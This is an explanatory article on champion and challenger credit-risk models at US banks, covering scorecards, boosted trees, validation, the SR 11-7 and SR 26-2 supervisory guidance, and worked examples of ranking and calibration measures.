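# Champion and challenger models in bank credit risk, and US supervisory guidance on model risk

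## How banks use credit-risk models and what champion and challenger mean

A credit-risk model estimates how likely a borrower is to fail to repay a loan. Banks use these models to decide whom to lend to and on what terms, and replace them from time to time as borrowers and the economy change. The champion is the model a bank currently uses for real decisions. A challenger is an alternative that the bank compares with the champion and could use in its place.

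US banks compare champion and challenger models under supervisory guidance on model risk, which is the harm a bank can suffer from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. SR 11-7, issued in 2011, shaped the practice until 17 April 2026, when the federal bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

### What goes into a model and what the bank does with the result

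A loan application gives the bank facts such as the applicant's income, time in the current job and time at the current address. A credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from many lenders, supplies the applicant's history with other lenders, including the age of the accounts, the balances and any late payments. Once the account is open, the bank also has its own record of what the customer borrows and repays. Fair, Isaac and Company's *Form 10-K* (1995), the annual report of the scoring firm now called FICO, distinguishes application scoring, which happens once, from behaviour scoring, in which the lender rescores each existing customer every month from purchases and payments.

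The model uses these inputs to estimate the borrower's probability of default (PD), which is the chance that the borrower defaults within a set period, often 12 months. It may instead produce a score that represents the PD, usually with higher numbers for safer borrowers.

In the simplest use, the bank approves applicants who score above a cutoff and declines the rest. It can also use the score to set the credit limit and the interest rate, since a riskier borrower has to pay more to cover expected losses. Fair, Isaac's customers used behaviour scores for smaller decisions too, such as whether to reissue an expiring card, or whether to put a message on a late payer's bill or phone them. Banks also use PDs to work out their reserves, the money they set aside for losses they expect on their loans, and in capital planning, where they estimate how much of their own funds they need to survive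 much worse losses. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, list capital planning alongside credit risk and fraud detection as common uses of predictive models.

These uses depend on different qualities of a model. A cutoff depends mostly on discrimination, which is how well the model ranks defaulters as riskier than borrowers who repay. Reserves and prices depend on calibration, which is how closely predicted default rates match observed ones. Suppose a bank has lent $10,000 to each of 1,000 borrowers, estimates their average PD at 4 percent and expects to lose 60 percent of the balance on each default. It expects 40 defaults and a loss of $240,000. If 60 borrowers default, the loss is $360,000, even if the model ranked all 1,000 correctly. A challenger can therefore discriminate better than the champion but be less well calibrated, or the reverse.

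### Scorecards and boosted trees

A logistic regression scorecard gives each fact about the borrower a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total, z, into a probability of default (PD) with the formula PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose z starts at −3, a PD of 4.7 percent. Heavy use of existing card limits adds 0.9, and five years at the same address subtracts 0.4. An applicant with both ends up at −2.5, a PD of 7.6 percent. The bank can rescale the weights into whole points and print them in a table, so anyone can see how each answer affected the applicant's score. Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, recounts that Fair, Isaac designed its first scorecards, in 1958, for clerks in small-town loan offices who could add on the spot but would have struggled to multiply.

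Gradient-boosted trees start with a small decision tree, which sorts borrowers by a few yes-or-no questions and gives each group its own adjustment to the risk estimate. The software then fits another tree to the remaining errors and repeats this for perhaps several hundred rounds. The PD is calculated from the sum of all the trees. This method can pick up combinations of factors that a scorecard misses unless its developer thought to include them. For example, heavy card use may be a much stronger sign of risk in a borrower with a six-month credit record than in one with a twenty-year record. But the trees can also fit chance patterns in the loans used to build the model, and the result can't be explained with a single table of points.

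### One model from development to replacement

A hypothetical bank makes about 2,500 three-year personal loans a month. In July 2025 its model developers, statisticians in the credit-risk department, start work on a replacement for an ageing scorecard.

They have to decide what counts as a default, and they settle on a borrower falling 90 days behind at any time in the first 12 months of the loan. The length of this period, called the default window, is partly arbitrary, since a borrower who gets into trouble in month 14 is counted as good. Fair, Isaac's early analysts, working from paper files, had the same problem. As Poon describes it, they needed two snapshots of each borrower, one at application and one later, and a file that looked good at the later date might simply not have gone bad yet. Lenders also disagreed about how many missed payments made a borrower bad.

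The window also limits how recent the data can be. In July 2025, loans from after June 2024 have not had their full 12 months, so the developers leave them out. Bankers call the loans made in the same period a vintage, and here the usable vintages stop a year before the work begins. The developers divide them like this:

| When the bank made the loans | Loans | 12-month outcomes complete | Purpose |
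|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to December 2023, a random 70 percent | 42,000 | End of 2024 | Fitting the model |
| January 2022 to December 2023, the other 30 percent | 18,000 | End of 2024 | Out-of-sample test |
| January to June 2024 | 15,000 | End of June 2025 | Out-of-time test |

The 60,000 loans from 2022 and 2023 are the development sample. The developers fit several candidate models to 42,000 of them. In-sample results, measured on those same 42,000 loans, overstate how well every candidate predicts, because the developers chose the weights to fit those outcomes. The out-of-sample test, on the other 18,000, shows whether a candidate captures more than the quirks of the 42,000. It reveals little about the effect of changes over time, because a random split gives both groups the same economy, marketing and lending policy.

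The out-of-time test is closer to how the model will be used, but it only works if the developers fix the model and its data preparation beforehand. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), for example, prepares the later borrowers' data in the same way as the development sample, using the same fixed values, so that no information from the later period leaks into the model. On each test, the developers check calibration and measure discrimination with statistics such as the AUC and KS, each of which summarizes how well the model ranks borrowers as a single number.

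Machine-learning developers and scorecard builders often use the word validation differently. In machine learning, validation data are often the cases a developer uses to compare settings and pick the best. Scorecard builders tend to keep validation data for an independent check, for which machine-learning practitioners use test data. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) says this difference is less critical for simple models such as logistic regression than in comparisons with flexible ones such as gradient boosting. If a bank has used a sample to pick the winning model, that model's result on the sample is no longer an independent check, whatever the sample is called.

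Bank supervisors use "validation" more broadly, to mean a critical review of whether a model is sound, performs as expected and suits its use. At the invented bank, a separate team of validators does this in early 2026. They question the developers' assumptions, examine the data, rerun the tests and record where the model should not be used. Developers can do some of the early checking, as Sudjianto and Zhang accept, so long as independent people then review it critically. Lending managers, who will use the scores, comment throughout. A committee of senior risk and business managers approves the model. Validation generally comes before first use, though the Federal Reserve's guidance allows exceptions in urgent cases, when a bank might restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely.

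The bank's technology staff put the new scorecard into production in July 2026, making it the champion. The credit-risk department then monitors it by comparing scores and defaults with what the developers expected, and the validators review the results. Internal auditors judge whether the whole process is rigorous, but they do not redo the modelling.

A scorecard's predictions will eventually become less accurate. The bank may then adjust its PDs to recent default rates, refit the same design to newer loans, or build a different model. The boundaries between these options are loose. For instance, *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) counts complete retraining as recalibration, whether it uses old and new data together or the new data alone. Retraining can change the ranking of borrowers as well as the level of the PDs, so it is better to test a retrained champion as a challenger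 than to treat the retraining as routine maintenance. Once a challenger is approved, the bank retires the old model and the process starts again.

### Three things people call a challenger

In most recent research, the challenger is a model that could replace the champion. *PDx* (2025), a system for digital lending, compares the champion with new and existing challengers every month, using the most recent out-of-time loans, before the next deployment. *AI-BAAM* (2025), which scores small businesses in Malaysia from their bank statements, keeps one champion in production and evaluates retrained challengers in parallel. If a challenger consistently does better, the software alerts bank officers, who review the results and promote it. A challenger can also use the same method as the champion but different data, as in *The Challenger* (2025). The champion, which the paper calls the incumbent,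 uses seven traditional facts about each borrower. The challenger adds 20 more about the borrower's accounts and two derived from the loan grade assigned by LendingClub, an online lender.

Validators also build benchmark models to check the champion, and some banks call these challengers too. For example, a validator might fit boosted trees to the loans used to develop a scorecard and see how much predictive information the scorecard leaves unused. If the trees do much better, the developers need to explain why, and they may find that the scorecard is missing a variable. The bank doesn't have to be willing to put the trees into production, so the validator can skip the documentation and systems work that a real candidate would need. A report that "the challenger outperformed" may therefore be a recommendation to switch models or only a question for the developers, depending on which kind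 of challenger it was.

Challenger also commonly means a rival strategy. The bank can keep the same score but change how it uses it, for example by lowering the cutoff or by offering customers with a given score a limit of $8,000 instead of $5,000. Some tests mix the two kinds of challenger. FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management* allows a challenger to differ from the champion in its business rules or its risk model.

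Models and strategies need different evidence. A bank can compare two models by scoring the same past borrowers with both and checking which borrowers defaulted. But a strategy changes what happens to the borrower, so old records can only support a guess about its results. For example, the bank never saw how a customer with a $5,000 limit would have behaved with $8,000. FICO therefore distinguishes between simulation, which projects a strategy's results from historical data, and champion/challenger testing, in which the lender uses the strategy on some of its customers and observes the actual results.

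### Where the terms came from

An early, firmly dated use of "champion" and "challenger" refers to strategies. Fair, Isaac's annual report for the year to September 1995 describes TRIAD, the company's software for managing credit accounts, which included a component named "Champion and Challenger Strategy Software". The champion was the set of rules, such as those for setting credit limits, that management thought most effective at the time. A challenger was a different set with a realistic chance of doing better. Lenders could run both at once and decide what share of accounts went to each. They might try a very different challenger on only a tiny fraction of accounts, then add more if the results held up. By the time of Fair, Isaac and Company's *Form 10-K* (1996), the firm had extended the idea from existing accounts to new applications with a product called StrategyWare.

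The practice is older than those reports. In 1989 GE Capital, a large card lender, let its collections managers handle one set of overdue accounts by their own judgment and used a computer model called PAYMENT to decide how to treat another. After a few months PAYMENT had recovered 7 percent more debt, and its lead was about 9 percent once the researchers counted the money it saved by leaving more customers alone. This was in effect a champion/challenger test, but the American Economic Association's *The quiet revolution in debt collection* (2017), which describes it, uses neither word. FICO dates TRIAD's launch to the mid-1980s, so the terms may go back that far, but a vendor's later account of its own product is weak evidence. It is still unclear who coined them.

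The older sense has persisted. Experian's *Champion/Challenger collections strategy testing* (2009) applies the terms to strategies for collecting from late payers, with no rival risk model involved. The standard has loosened somewhat now that the terms also apply to models. A challenger model can outperform the champion entirely on loans the bank made years ago, whereas a TRIAD challenger had to do so on live accounts. The shared name makes the two tests sound more alike than they are.

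### Choosing on old loans for new ones

A bank that chooses a model using past loans assumes that future borrowers will be similar enough to past ones. Fair, Isaac told its investors in 1995 that scoring algorithms can become less effective as the population of applicants or customers changes. It said many of the causes were unknown or poorly understood, and attributed others to the economy or to changes in marketing. For example, a bank that starts advertising online may attract people who are very different from those in its development sample.

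Defaults also take time to appear. FICO's *Adaptive Control* acknowledges that an action's full impact may not be visible for months or years. At the invented bank, the newest loan used to develop the scorecard was two and a half years old when the scorecard went live. The first loans approved with it, from July 2026, complete their 12-month window in July 2027, with two years of payments still to come. Early missed payments will give some warning before then. But if the developers chose the wrong candidate, the bank will have made about 30,000 loans with it before the first month's vintage has a full set of outcomes.

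## What US supervisory guidance has asked of banks

Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks, the Federal Reserve oversees bank holding companies and state-chartered banks that belong to its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) oversees most other state-chartered banks. Their examiners review how banks lend and manage risk. The agencies also publish guidance, which describes what they consider sound practice but does not have the force of law.

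Neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 contains the words "champion" or "challenger", so a quotation that requires a "challenger model" does not come from SR 11-7. The agencies did, however, say a good deal about comparing models and about what a bank should know before replacing one.

### The 1997 bulletin on credit scoring

The OCC issued *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) in response to problems that examiners had found at banks. Some banks' staff lacked the training or data to monitor a scorecard. Other banks used a scorecard for new products or regions without checking that it worked there, or overrode its results too often. The OCC told banks to check their scorecards regularly and to treat the vendor's recommended checks as a minimum.

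The OCC gave an example of a scorecard that still ranks risk, which developers often asserted was enough to make a model valid, but is no longer well calibrated. At a score of 200, the development sample has 60 good accounts for each bad one. Among later borrowers with the same score, the ratio is only 30 to 1, and the odds have fallen in the same proportion at other scores. The scorecard still discriminates between good and bad accounts, but the original odds now understate risk. At a score of 200, the share of bad accounts has risen from 1.6 to 3.2 percent.

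If high scorers are also no longer much safer than low scorers, the scorecard is losing its ability to rank borrowers by risk. Even then, the OCC did not tell the bank to replace it. The decision depended on how much risk the bank would accept, how much it wanted to lend, and whether the losses from extra bad accounts exceeded the cost of a new scorecard. The bank could raise its cutoff, restrict lending to groups it expected to do better, build or buy a new model, or do nothing if it was reasonably certain the change was temporary.

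The OCC estimated that a new model might take 12 to 24 months to develop and validate. That lead time is a practical reason to work on a challenger while the champion still performs well, although the OCC did not make this argument.

The OCC also described a case in which a new model would not help. A bank mails a loan offer to people within a range of scores, and the weaker borrowers accept it much more often than the bank expected. Suppose the bank expects to lend equally to the lower and upper halves of the range and to lose 6 percent on the lower half and 2 percent on the upper, for an overall loss of 4 percent. If 80 percent of the lending goes to the lower half, the loss is 5.2 percent, even though each half performs exactly as the scorecard predicted. The error is in the forecast of who would accept, so a challenger that predicts default slightly better would not fix it.

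### SR 11-7 and effective challenge

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) covered every kind of model a bank used, from loan approval to securities pricing. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 11-7 and the OCC as Bulletin 2011-12. The FDIC adopted it in June 2017 with technical changes, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that withdrew the guidance.

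The guiding principle of the supervisory guidance was effective challenge, meaning critical review by experts with the competence, independence and standing to get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on people rather than on challenger models, so a validator can provide it without building one. Running several challenger models does not meet the principle if the bank's managers ignore the results.

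The agencies thought reviewers had better incentives when they worked separately from the developers and when the bank rewarded critical reviews. Reviewers also needed the technical skill to understand the model and enough influence to make others act on their findings. A bank could show this influence by citing cases in which validation had led to a change.

The agencies welcomed criticism from a model's users but were wary of relying on it. A lending manager whose bonus depends on loan volume will complain about a scorecard that declines too many applicants, but has much less reason to complain about one that approves too many.

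### The three parts of validation

The agencies divided validation into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

A review of conceptual soundness covered the model's design and the evidence for it. Validators asked why the developers had chosen the method and the variables, and whether the development sample resembled the bank's own borrowers. Both developers and validators were expected to compare the model with alternative approaches. The agencies also recommended sensitivity analysis, which means changing an input slightly to see how much the output changes. If an extra $100 of monthly income cuts a borrower's PD from 9 percent to 3 percent, the model is probably unstable.

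Ongoing monitoring began when the model went into production. Bank staff checked that the data and computer code still worked as intended, and they tracked when someone overrode the model. If overrides consistently improved the results, the model probably needed revision. Monitoring also included benchmarking, which meant comparing a model's inputs and outputs with other data or models. For credit risk, the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested comparisons with models from vendors or industry consortia and with data from credit bureaus.

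Suppose a scorecard gives a group of borrowers an average PD of 3 percent and a vendor's model, used as a benchmark, gives them 5 percent. The agencies wanted the bank to find out why. They cautioned that the difference did not prove the scorecard wrong, because the benchmark was only another prediction. They also advised caution when the two models agreed. Two models fitted to the same prosperous years might both predict 3 percent when the true PD was higher.

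Outcomes analysis compared predictions with what borrowers later did. The agencies asked for a range of tests, because some are better at checking ranking and others at checking the accuracy of a forecast. Back-testing, one form of outcomes analysis, had to use loans from a period that the developers had not used. The bank also had to observe those loans for the full period of the forecast, which is 12 months for a 12-month PD. Good results on the development loans, or on a holdout sample set apart from them, were "not substitutes for back-testing".

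At the hypothetical bank with the July 2025 scorecard project, the 18,000 randomly chosen loans from 2022 and 2023 would not have met this definition, but the 15,000 from early 2024 would have if the developers had not used them to choose or adjust the model. For models with longer forecasts, the agencies wanted early-warning measures that began soon after launch, in addition to the full back-test.

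### Testing an adjusted model beside the original

SR 11-7 came closest to a champion/challenger test in its passage on adjusting existing models. Banks often adjust a model to use new data or because its performance has declined. The agencies called for "parallel outcomes analysis", in which the bank compares the forecasts of both the original and the adjusted model with actual outcomes. If the adjusted model did not outperform the original, the agencies thought it would likely need further changes, or even a complete redesign, before it replaced the original.

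This comparison catches a mistake that teams can easily make when they report only the new model's results. Suppose the champion had an AUC of 0.74 at launch, and a version retrained on newer loans has an AUC of 0.76. The higher AUC may only mean that the newer borrowers are easier to rank, and the old champion might also score 0.76 on them. The bank can check this easily because it already has both models and the outcomes.

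In this passage, the agencies did not specify how large an improvement had to be, how many loans the comparison needed, or whether the outcomes had to come from after the development period. They wrote only about adjusted models, so applying the test to an entirely new challenger was an extension, though an obvious one. They did not ask the bank to decide beforehand how it would choose between models, but they did ask managers to document the information that led to their choice, which at least gave validators something to examine afterwards.

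### Examiners' checklists and community banks

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a booklet for its examiners, used "challenger model" as another name for a benchmark model. Developers typically built one while working on the model they intended to put into production, then compared the two. A challenger in this sense could therefore exist before there was any champion. Validators could also build one later to track the production model.

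This is mostly the benchmark kind of challenger, but the OCC did allow it to replace the production model temporarily. If the production model was underperforming and the bank could not explain why the two models differed, the bank could use the benchmark until it fixed the problem. A bank that wanted this option would need a benchmark that its systems could run.

The booklet defined back-testing more loosely than SR 11-7 did. Its glossary covered both out-of-time tests and comparisons within the development period, which it called "in-sample back-testing". A bank that reported a successful back-test could have meant either, and the two give very different evidence of how a model would perform on later loans.

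Much of the booklet consisted of examination procedures and yes-or-no questions. For example, examiners could ask whether validation included all three parts and whether the bank reviewed each model to see if it was working as intended. The OCC told examiners to use only the relevant procedures, but a bank that expected these questions had an obvious reason to make sure it could answer yes to all of them.

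The OCC's *Model Risk Management*, a bulletin of 6 October 2025, addressed the effects of model risk guidance on community banks, which the OCC defines as those with up to $30 billion in assets. Even some small, simple banks had carried out full validations every year. Others had set up their own modelling teams in case a supplier's model failed, whether or not their risks justified the expense. The OCC said its guidance did not require community banks to validate models annually. It also promised not to criticize a community bank solely for how often or how extensively it validated its models, if its choice was reasonable for its risks.

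The OCC was right about the wording. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but that review could simply confirm earlier work. Full validation was to happen at "some fixed interval", which the bank could choose. But the agencies were partly responsible for the misunderstanding, because SR 11-7 did mention an annual deadline and told banks to have contingency plans for losing a vendor's model.

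### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued SR 26-2 together on 17 April 2026. The attached guidance is 12 pages, compared with 21 for the 2011 text. The OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13 and withdrew the 1997 bulletin and the examiners' booklet the same day.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Quantitative methods that use statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to produce estimates | "Complex" quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory; not simple arithmetic, or fixed rules without such theory |
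| Size of bank | All banks under the agencies' supervision, with simpler practices at simpler banks | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets, and some smaller ones with significant model risk |
| Materiality | Effect of models on the bank's decisions and finances | Each model's exposure and purpose; for an immaterial model, identification and monitoring may be enough |
| Timing of validation | Before use, then a review at least once a year | Generally before use, then at a frequency that suits the model |
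| Independence | Generally, validators with no responsibility for the model and no stake in the result | Enough independence to be objective; rigour matters more than organizational structure |
| Out-of-time testing | Back-testing on a period outside development | One of several tests that a bank may use |
| Benchmarking | A standard part of ongoing monitoring | A possible way to assess conceptual soundness |
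| Adjusted model beside the original | An important test before replacement | No mention |
| Vendor models | Same principles as for in-house models, plus evidence from the vendor and a contingency plan | Same principles, with no mention of a contingency plan |

On the most natural reading of the new definition, a credit scorecard is still a model, even though a clerk can add up the points by hand, because the points come from a statistical analysis of past loans. A challenger strategy may not be a model. A rule that gives every customer above a certain score an $8,000 limit could fall outside the guidance if it has no statistical or financial theory behind it, even though the score itself falls inside.

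Materiality now has a more definite meaning, based on a model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, which the bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. As for purpose, the agencies generally consider models riskier if they are used to manage financial risk or help meet regulatory requirements. A large bank's main credit scorecard is likely to be material on both grounds and so to need rigorous oversight. A challenger that has not yet made any lending decisions has little exposure, so the bank could reasonably check it lightly at first, then more thoroughly before it takes over the champion's portfolio.

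SR 26-2 treats out-of-time testing more clearly but less forcefully than SR 11-7 did. SR 11-7 described such a test as back-testing. SR 26-2 uses the term "out-of-time testing", but lists it among things that testing "may include". The agencies kept outcomes analysis as a part of validation and mention back-testing as one form of it. They dropped the definition of back-testing that ruled out the development period, along with the warning about holdout samples. The guidance therefore no longer explains why testing a challenger only on a random holdout sample is not enough.

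SR 26-2 also no longer asks banks to test an adjusted model alongside the original. It still tells them to consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model that departs meaningfully from expectations, but it gives no advice on how to establish that the new version is better. It no longer asks managers to document why they selected a model, and it no longer refers to recently retired models in the bank's model inventory. A bank that wants to compare a new champion with its predecessor still has to keep the predecessor in working order.

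The agencies have changed where they suggest benchmarking more than they have cut back on it. They now suggest it for models whose theoretical construction is hard to evaluate. This suits boosted trees, which are hard to review directly. A reviewer can use a simpler logistic regression scorecard as the benchmark, compare its predictions with those of the trees, and look into the borrowers on whom the two models disagree most.

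SR 26-2 keeps the principle of effective challenge, including the need for reviewers who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. It also mentions the conflict of interest that can arise between developers and validators, but it drops SR 11-7's general rule that validators should have no responsibility for the model and no stake in whether it passes. This is a change of emphasis, because SR 11-7 already allowed developers to do some of the validation work under independent review. It probably makes the most difference to banks with few modelling staff.

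The timing of validation matters most when a champion fails suddenly. Under SR 11-7, a bank could use a model before validating it if, for instance, it lacked the necessary data, but it had to tell senior management and set other controls. SR 26-2 makes an exception for urgent cases, so a bank whose champion breaks down in a recession can more easily justify using a challenger before validation is complete. That is sensible if the challenger is better, but the bank will not yet have finished checking whether it is.

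Vendor models can be champions, challengers or benchmarks, but in any of these roles the vendor may keep the code, data or method secret. SR 11-7 told banks to require evidence and test results from the vendor, to rely more on benchmarking and sensitivity analysis where they could not see inside the model, and to monitor the model using their own loan outcomes. Under SR 26-2, a bank should still understand the model's design, development data and performance, and either its own staff or outsiders can validate it. The agencies no longer advise banks to plan for the vendor going out of business, though a bank with its own tested challenger would already have such a plan.

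SR 26-2 also defines model risk more narrowly, referring only to adverse financial consequences, whereas the 2011 definition included damage to a bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve had already removed reputational risk from its examinations in June 2025, according to a notice on its *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to SR 11-7.

### Legal force

SR 11-7 told all banks to make sure their policies were consistent with its principles and "supervisory expectations". SR 26-2 is much more explicit about its limits, stating that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that the Federal Reserve and the other agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. The footnote also cites each agency's existing regulations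 on the role of guidance, so the principle that guidance does not bind banks was not new in 2026.

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets replaces its main scorecard after testing the challenger only on a random holdout sample. An examiner can't criticize the bank for departing from SR 26-2, which in any case lists out-of-time testing only as an option. If defaults then reach twice the predicted rate, and the bank keeps lending at the same prices with reserves based on the old PDs, the examiner could argue that this is an unsafe or unsound practice. The argument would have to rest on the danger to the bank, and the lack of out-of-time testing would be part of the evidence.

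Some duties come from regulations and do not depend on the guidance. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to review the performance of their scoring systems periodically, as the OCC explained in 1997. Withdrawing the 1997 bulletin did not remove that duty. The OCC's 2021 booklet also noted that the capital rules required certain banks to review and validate particular models. A bank therefore has to know what each model is used for before it can tell which of that model's tests are optional.

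### The case for flexibility and the case against it

The OCC's reporting on community banks is the best evidence for a more flexible approach. When staff spend weeks revalidating a minor model that has not changed, they have less time for the main credit scorecard. The agencies also argue that the same practice can be effective at one bank but not another, since similar models may carry different risks. A bank with two statisticians can't build a separate validation department, but one may be able to review the other's work properly.

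Flexibility might also make it easier to replace a bad champion. If even a small change leads to a long and expensive validation, managers have a reason to keep an ageing model and adjust its results by hand. The OCC's old estimate for a new scorecard was 12 to 24 months, so saving even a few months on unnecessary documentation would reduce the number of loans a bank makes with a model it knows is weak.

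The agencies' reasoning in 2011 supports much of the case against the change in SR 26-2. They thought effective challenge needed influence as well as skill. Before SR 26-2, a validator who objected to a challenger model that lending managers liked could point to an expectation that examiners might check. Now the validator has to persuade the managers on the merits alone. Some will succeed, but they are most likely to fail when the new model promises more lending, which is when their objections matter most.

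Examiners may also be late to act against unsafe practices. In 1997 the OCC noted that the creditworthiness of newly accepted borrowers might not become apparent for 18 to 24 months. In 2011 the agencies warned that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times. The 2026 footnote does not require examiners to wait for losses, but they will find it hard to show that a practice is unsafe while nearly all borrowers are still repaying.

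The case for flexibility is convincing on annual validation, particularly at small banks. It is a much weaker reason for dropping the recommendation to compare an adjusted model with the original, or the warning that holdout samples are no substitute for back-testing. Both were short and concerned mistakes that a bank of any size can make. Since SR 26-2 is not binding, the agencies could have kept them as advice with little burden on anyone.

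Banks can still run these tests, and many large ones have had policies based on SR 11-7 for years. Loan data cannot yet show whether banks now test less and, if so, whether they choose worse models as a result, because loans made in the month SR 26-2 came out will not complete a 12-month default window until April 2027.

### Generative AI and the "Super Intelligence" framework

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces content such as text, or agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some autonomy. The agencies describe both as new and rapidly evolving, and leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. The guidance still covers other AI models, so it applies to a challenger that uses boosted trees as well as to a logistic regression scorecard.

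The scope of SR 26-2 is less clear for mixed systems. A bank might use a language model to summarize applicants' spending from their bank statements, then feed the summaries into an ordinary scorecard. SR 26-2 covers the scorecard but not the language model, and it has no rule for a probability of default that depends on both. The practical approach is to test the whole system on later loans, since an error in either part can lead to a bad lending decision.

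In April 2026 the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, and in particular on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

The OCC then issued a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November 2026. The OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and cites a presidential executive order for the term. The term is not limited to systems that surpass human ability. A boosted-tree credit model could fall under this definition, but a footnote states that the principles of Bulletin 2026-13 apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic. The framework is mainly for the systems that the April guidance left out.

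The OCC's framework covers credit decisions as well as uses such as payments and fraud detection. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible harm from a failure grows, however simple or advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can move money may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. For uses with serious consequences, the OCC suggests tighter limits on what the system can do alone, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. The OCC tells examiners not to treat Super Intelligence as a separate category of risk, and it expects to update the framework regularly.

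The framework is no more binding than SR 26-2. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) advises the law firm's clients that the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks. A national bank could now have a scorecard as its champion, covered by the April guidance, and a generative model as its challenger, covered by the November framework. Neither document explains how to compare the two models, but the bank can score the same later borrowers with both and see which predicted their defaults better.

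## Choosing among candidate models on development data

Before a bank tests a challenger on later borrowers, its developers have usually picked it from a larger group of candidate models. They may have tried different variables, ways of grouping incomes, and dozens of settings for boosted trees. They mostly compare these candidates on the development sample, because it has the most loans with known outcomes. They can choose the wrong model if they use a measure that doesn't suit its purpose, or if a candidate does well on these particular loans by luck.

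### Measures of ranking and calibration

The AUC compares every defaulter with every non-defaulter. A pair scores 1 if the model gives the defaulter the higher PD, ½ if the PDs are equal and 0 otherwise.

AUC = total score of all pairs / (number of defaulters × number of non-defaulters)

AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of defaulters the bank would decline against the share of non-defaulters it would decline, at every possible cutoff. Ranking applicants at random gives an AUC of about 0.5, and ranking them perfectly gives 1.

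The Gini coefficient puts the same information on a scale where random ranking is 0:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

According to Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve is the most widely used measure of scorecard performance in UK and EU retail banking.

The KS statistic looks for the single cutoff that best separates the two groups:

KS = largest gap, over all cutoffs, between the share of defaulters above the cutoff and the share of non-defaulters above it

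That cutoff may be far from the one the bank actually uses.

Doubling every PD doesn't change these three measures, because the ranking stays the same, but it does change the Brier score and log loss. In both formulas, p is a borrower's PD, and y is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. Lower results are better.

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Log loss = −average of [y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

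Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A borrower who defaults with a PD of 0.1 percent adds almost 1 to the Brier total but 6.9 to the log loss total. Both measures combine ranking and calibration, so a poor result does not show which is weak. Their size also depends on the default rate. If 4 percent of borrowers default, giving everyone a PD of 4 percent produces a Brier score of 0.0384, which looks excellent even though identical PDs cannot help a bank choose between applicants.

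A calibration check is more direct. The developers sort borrowers into bands by PD and compare the expected and actual number of defaults in each band. For a band of n borrowers with an average PD of p and d defaults, they can calculate

z = (d − n × p) / √(n × p × (1 − p))

With 1,000 borrowers, a PD of 4 percent and 60 defaults, z is 3.2, which is too large to attribute to chance. The formula assumes that borrowers default independently. In a recession they don't, and large gaps between predicted and actual defaults become more common.

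### Ten borrowers and two models

Suppose two models score the same ten borrowers, of whom three default.

| Borrower | Outcome | Champion's PD | Challenger's PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Default | 60% | 35% |
| 2 | Default | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | Repaid | 45% | 25% |
| 4 | Repaid | 40% | 12% |
| 5 | Default | 35% | 22% |
| 6 | Repaid | 20% | 8% |
| 7 | Repaid | 18% | 7% |
| 8 | Repaid | 15% | 5% |
| 9 | Repaid | 10% | 4% |
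| 10 | Repaid | 7% | 2% |

There are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The champion gets two wrong, because it ranks borrowers 3 and 4 above borrower 5. The challenger gets one wrong.

| Measure | Champion | Challenger | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.905 | 0.952 | Challenger |
| Gini | 0.810 | 0.905 | Challenger |
| KS | 0.714 | 0.857 | Challenger |
| Brier score | 0.130 | 0.161 | Champion |
| Log loss | 0.412 | 0.445 | Champion |
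| Expected defaults (3 occurred) | 3.0 | 1.5 | Champion |

If the bank wants to approve the six safest borrowers, it should use the challenger, because all six that it ranks safest repay, while the champion's six include borrower 5, who defaults. The champion is better for setting reserves. If each loan is $10,000 and the bank loses 60 percent of the balance on a default, the champion's PDs imply a loss of $18,000, which matches the actual loss, while the challenger's imply $9,000.

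Poor calibration is usually easier to repair than poor ranking. If the bank doubles all the challenger's PDs, the expected number of defaults rises to 3.0 and the Brier score falls to 0.093, which is better than the champion's. A real bank would have to estimate this correction on one set of loans and check it on another.

A scorecard with a higher Gini can also lead to worse lending decisions. Hand (2004), in *Good practice in retail credit scorecard assessment*, gives an example in which 10 percent of applicants are bad risks and the bank approves everyone above a fixed score. With one scorecard, the Gini among approved borrowers is 0.32 and 4.72 percent of them go bad. With another, the Gini is 0.63 but 5.25 percent go bad. The second scorecard puts many bad borrowers just above the cutoff. They rank low among approved borrowers, which raises the Gini, but the bank still lends to them.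 Hand recommends judging an application scorecard by the bad rate among the applicants it accepts.

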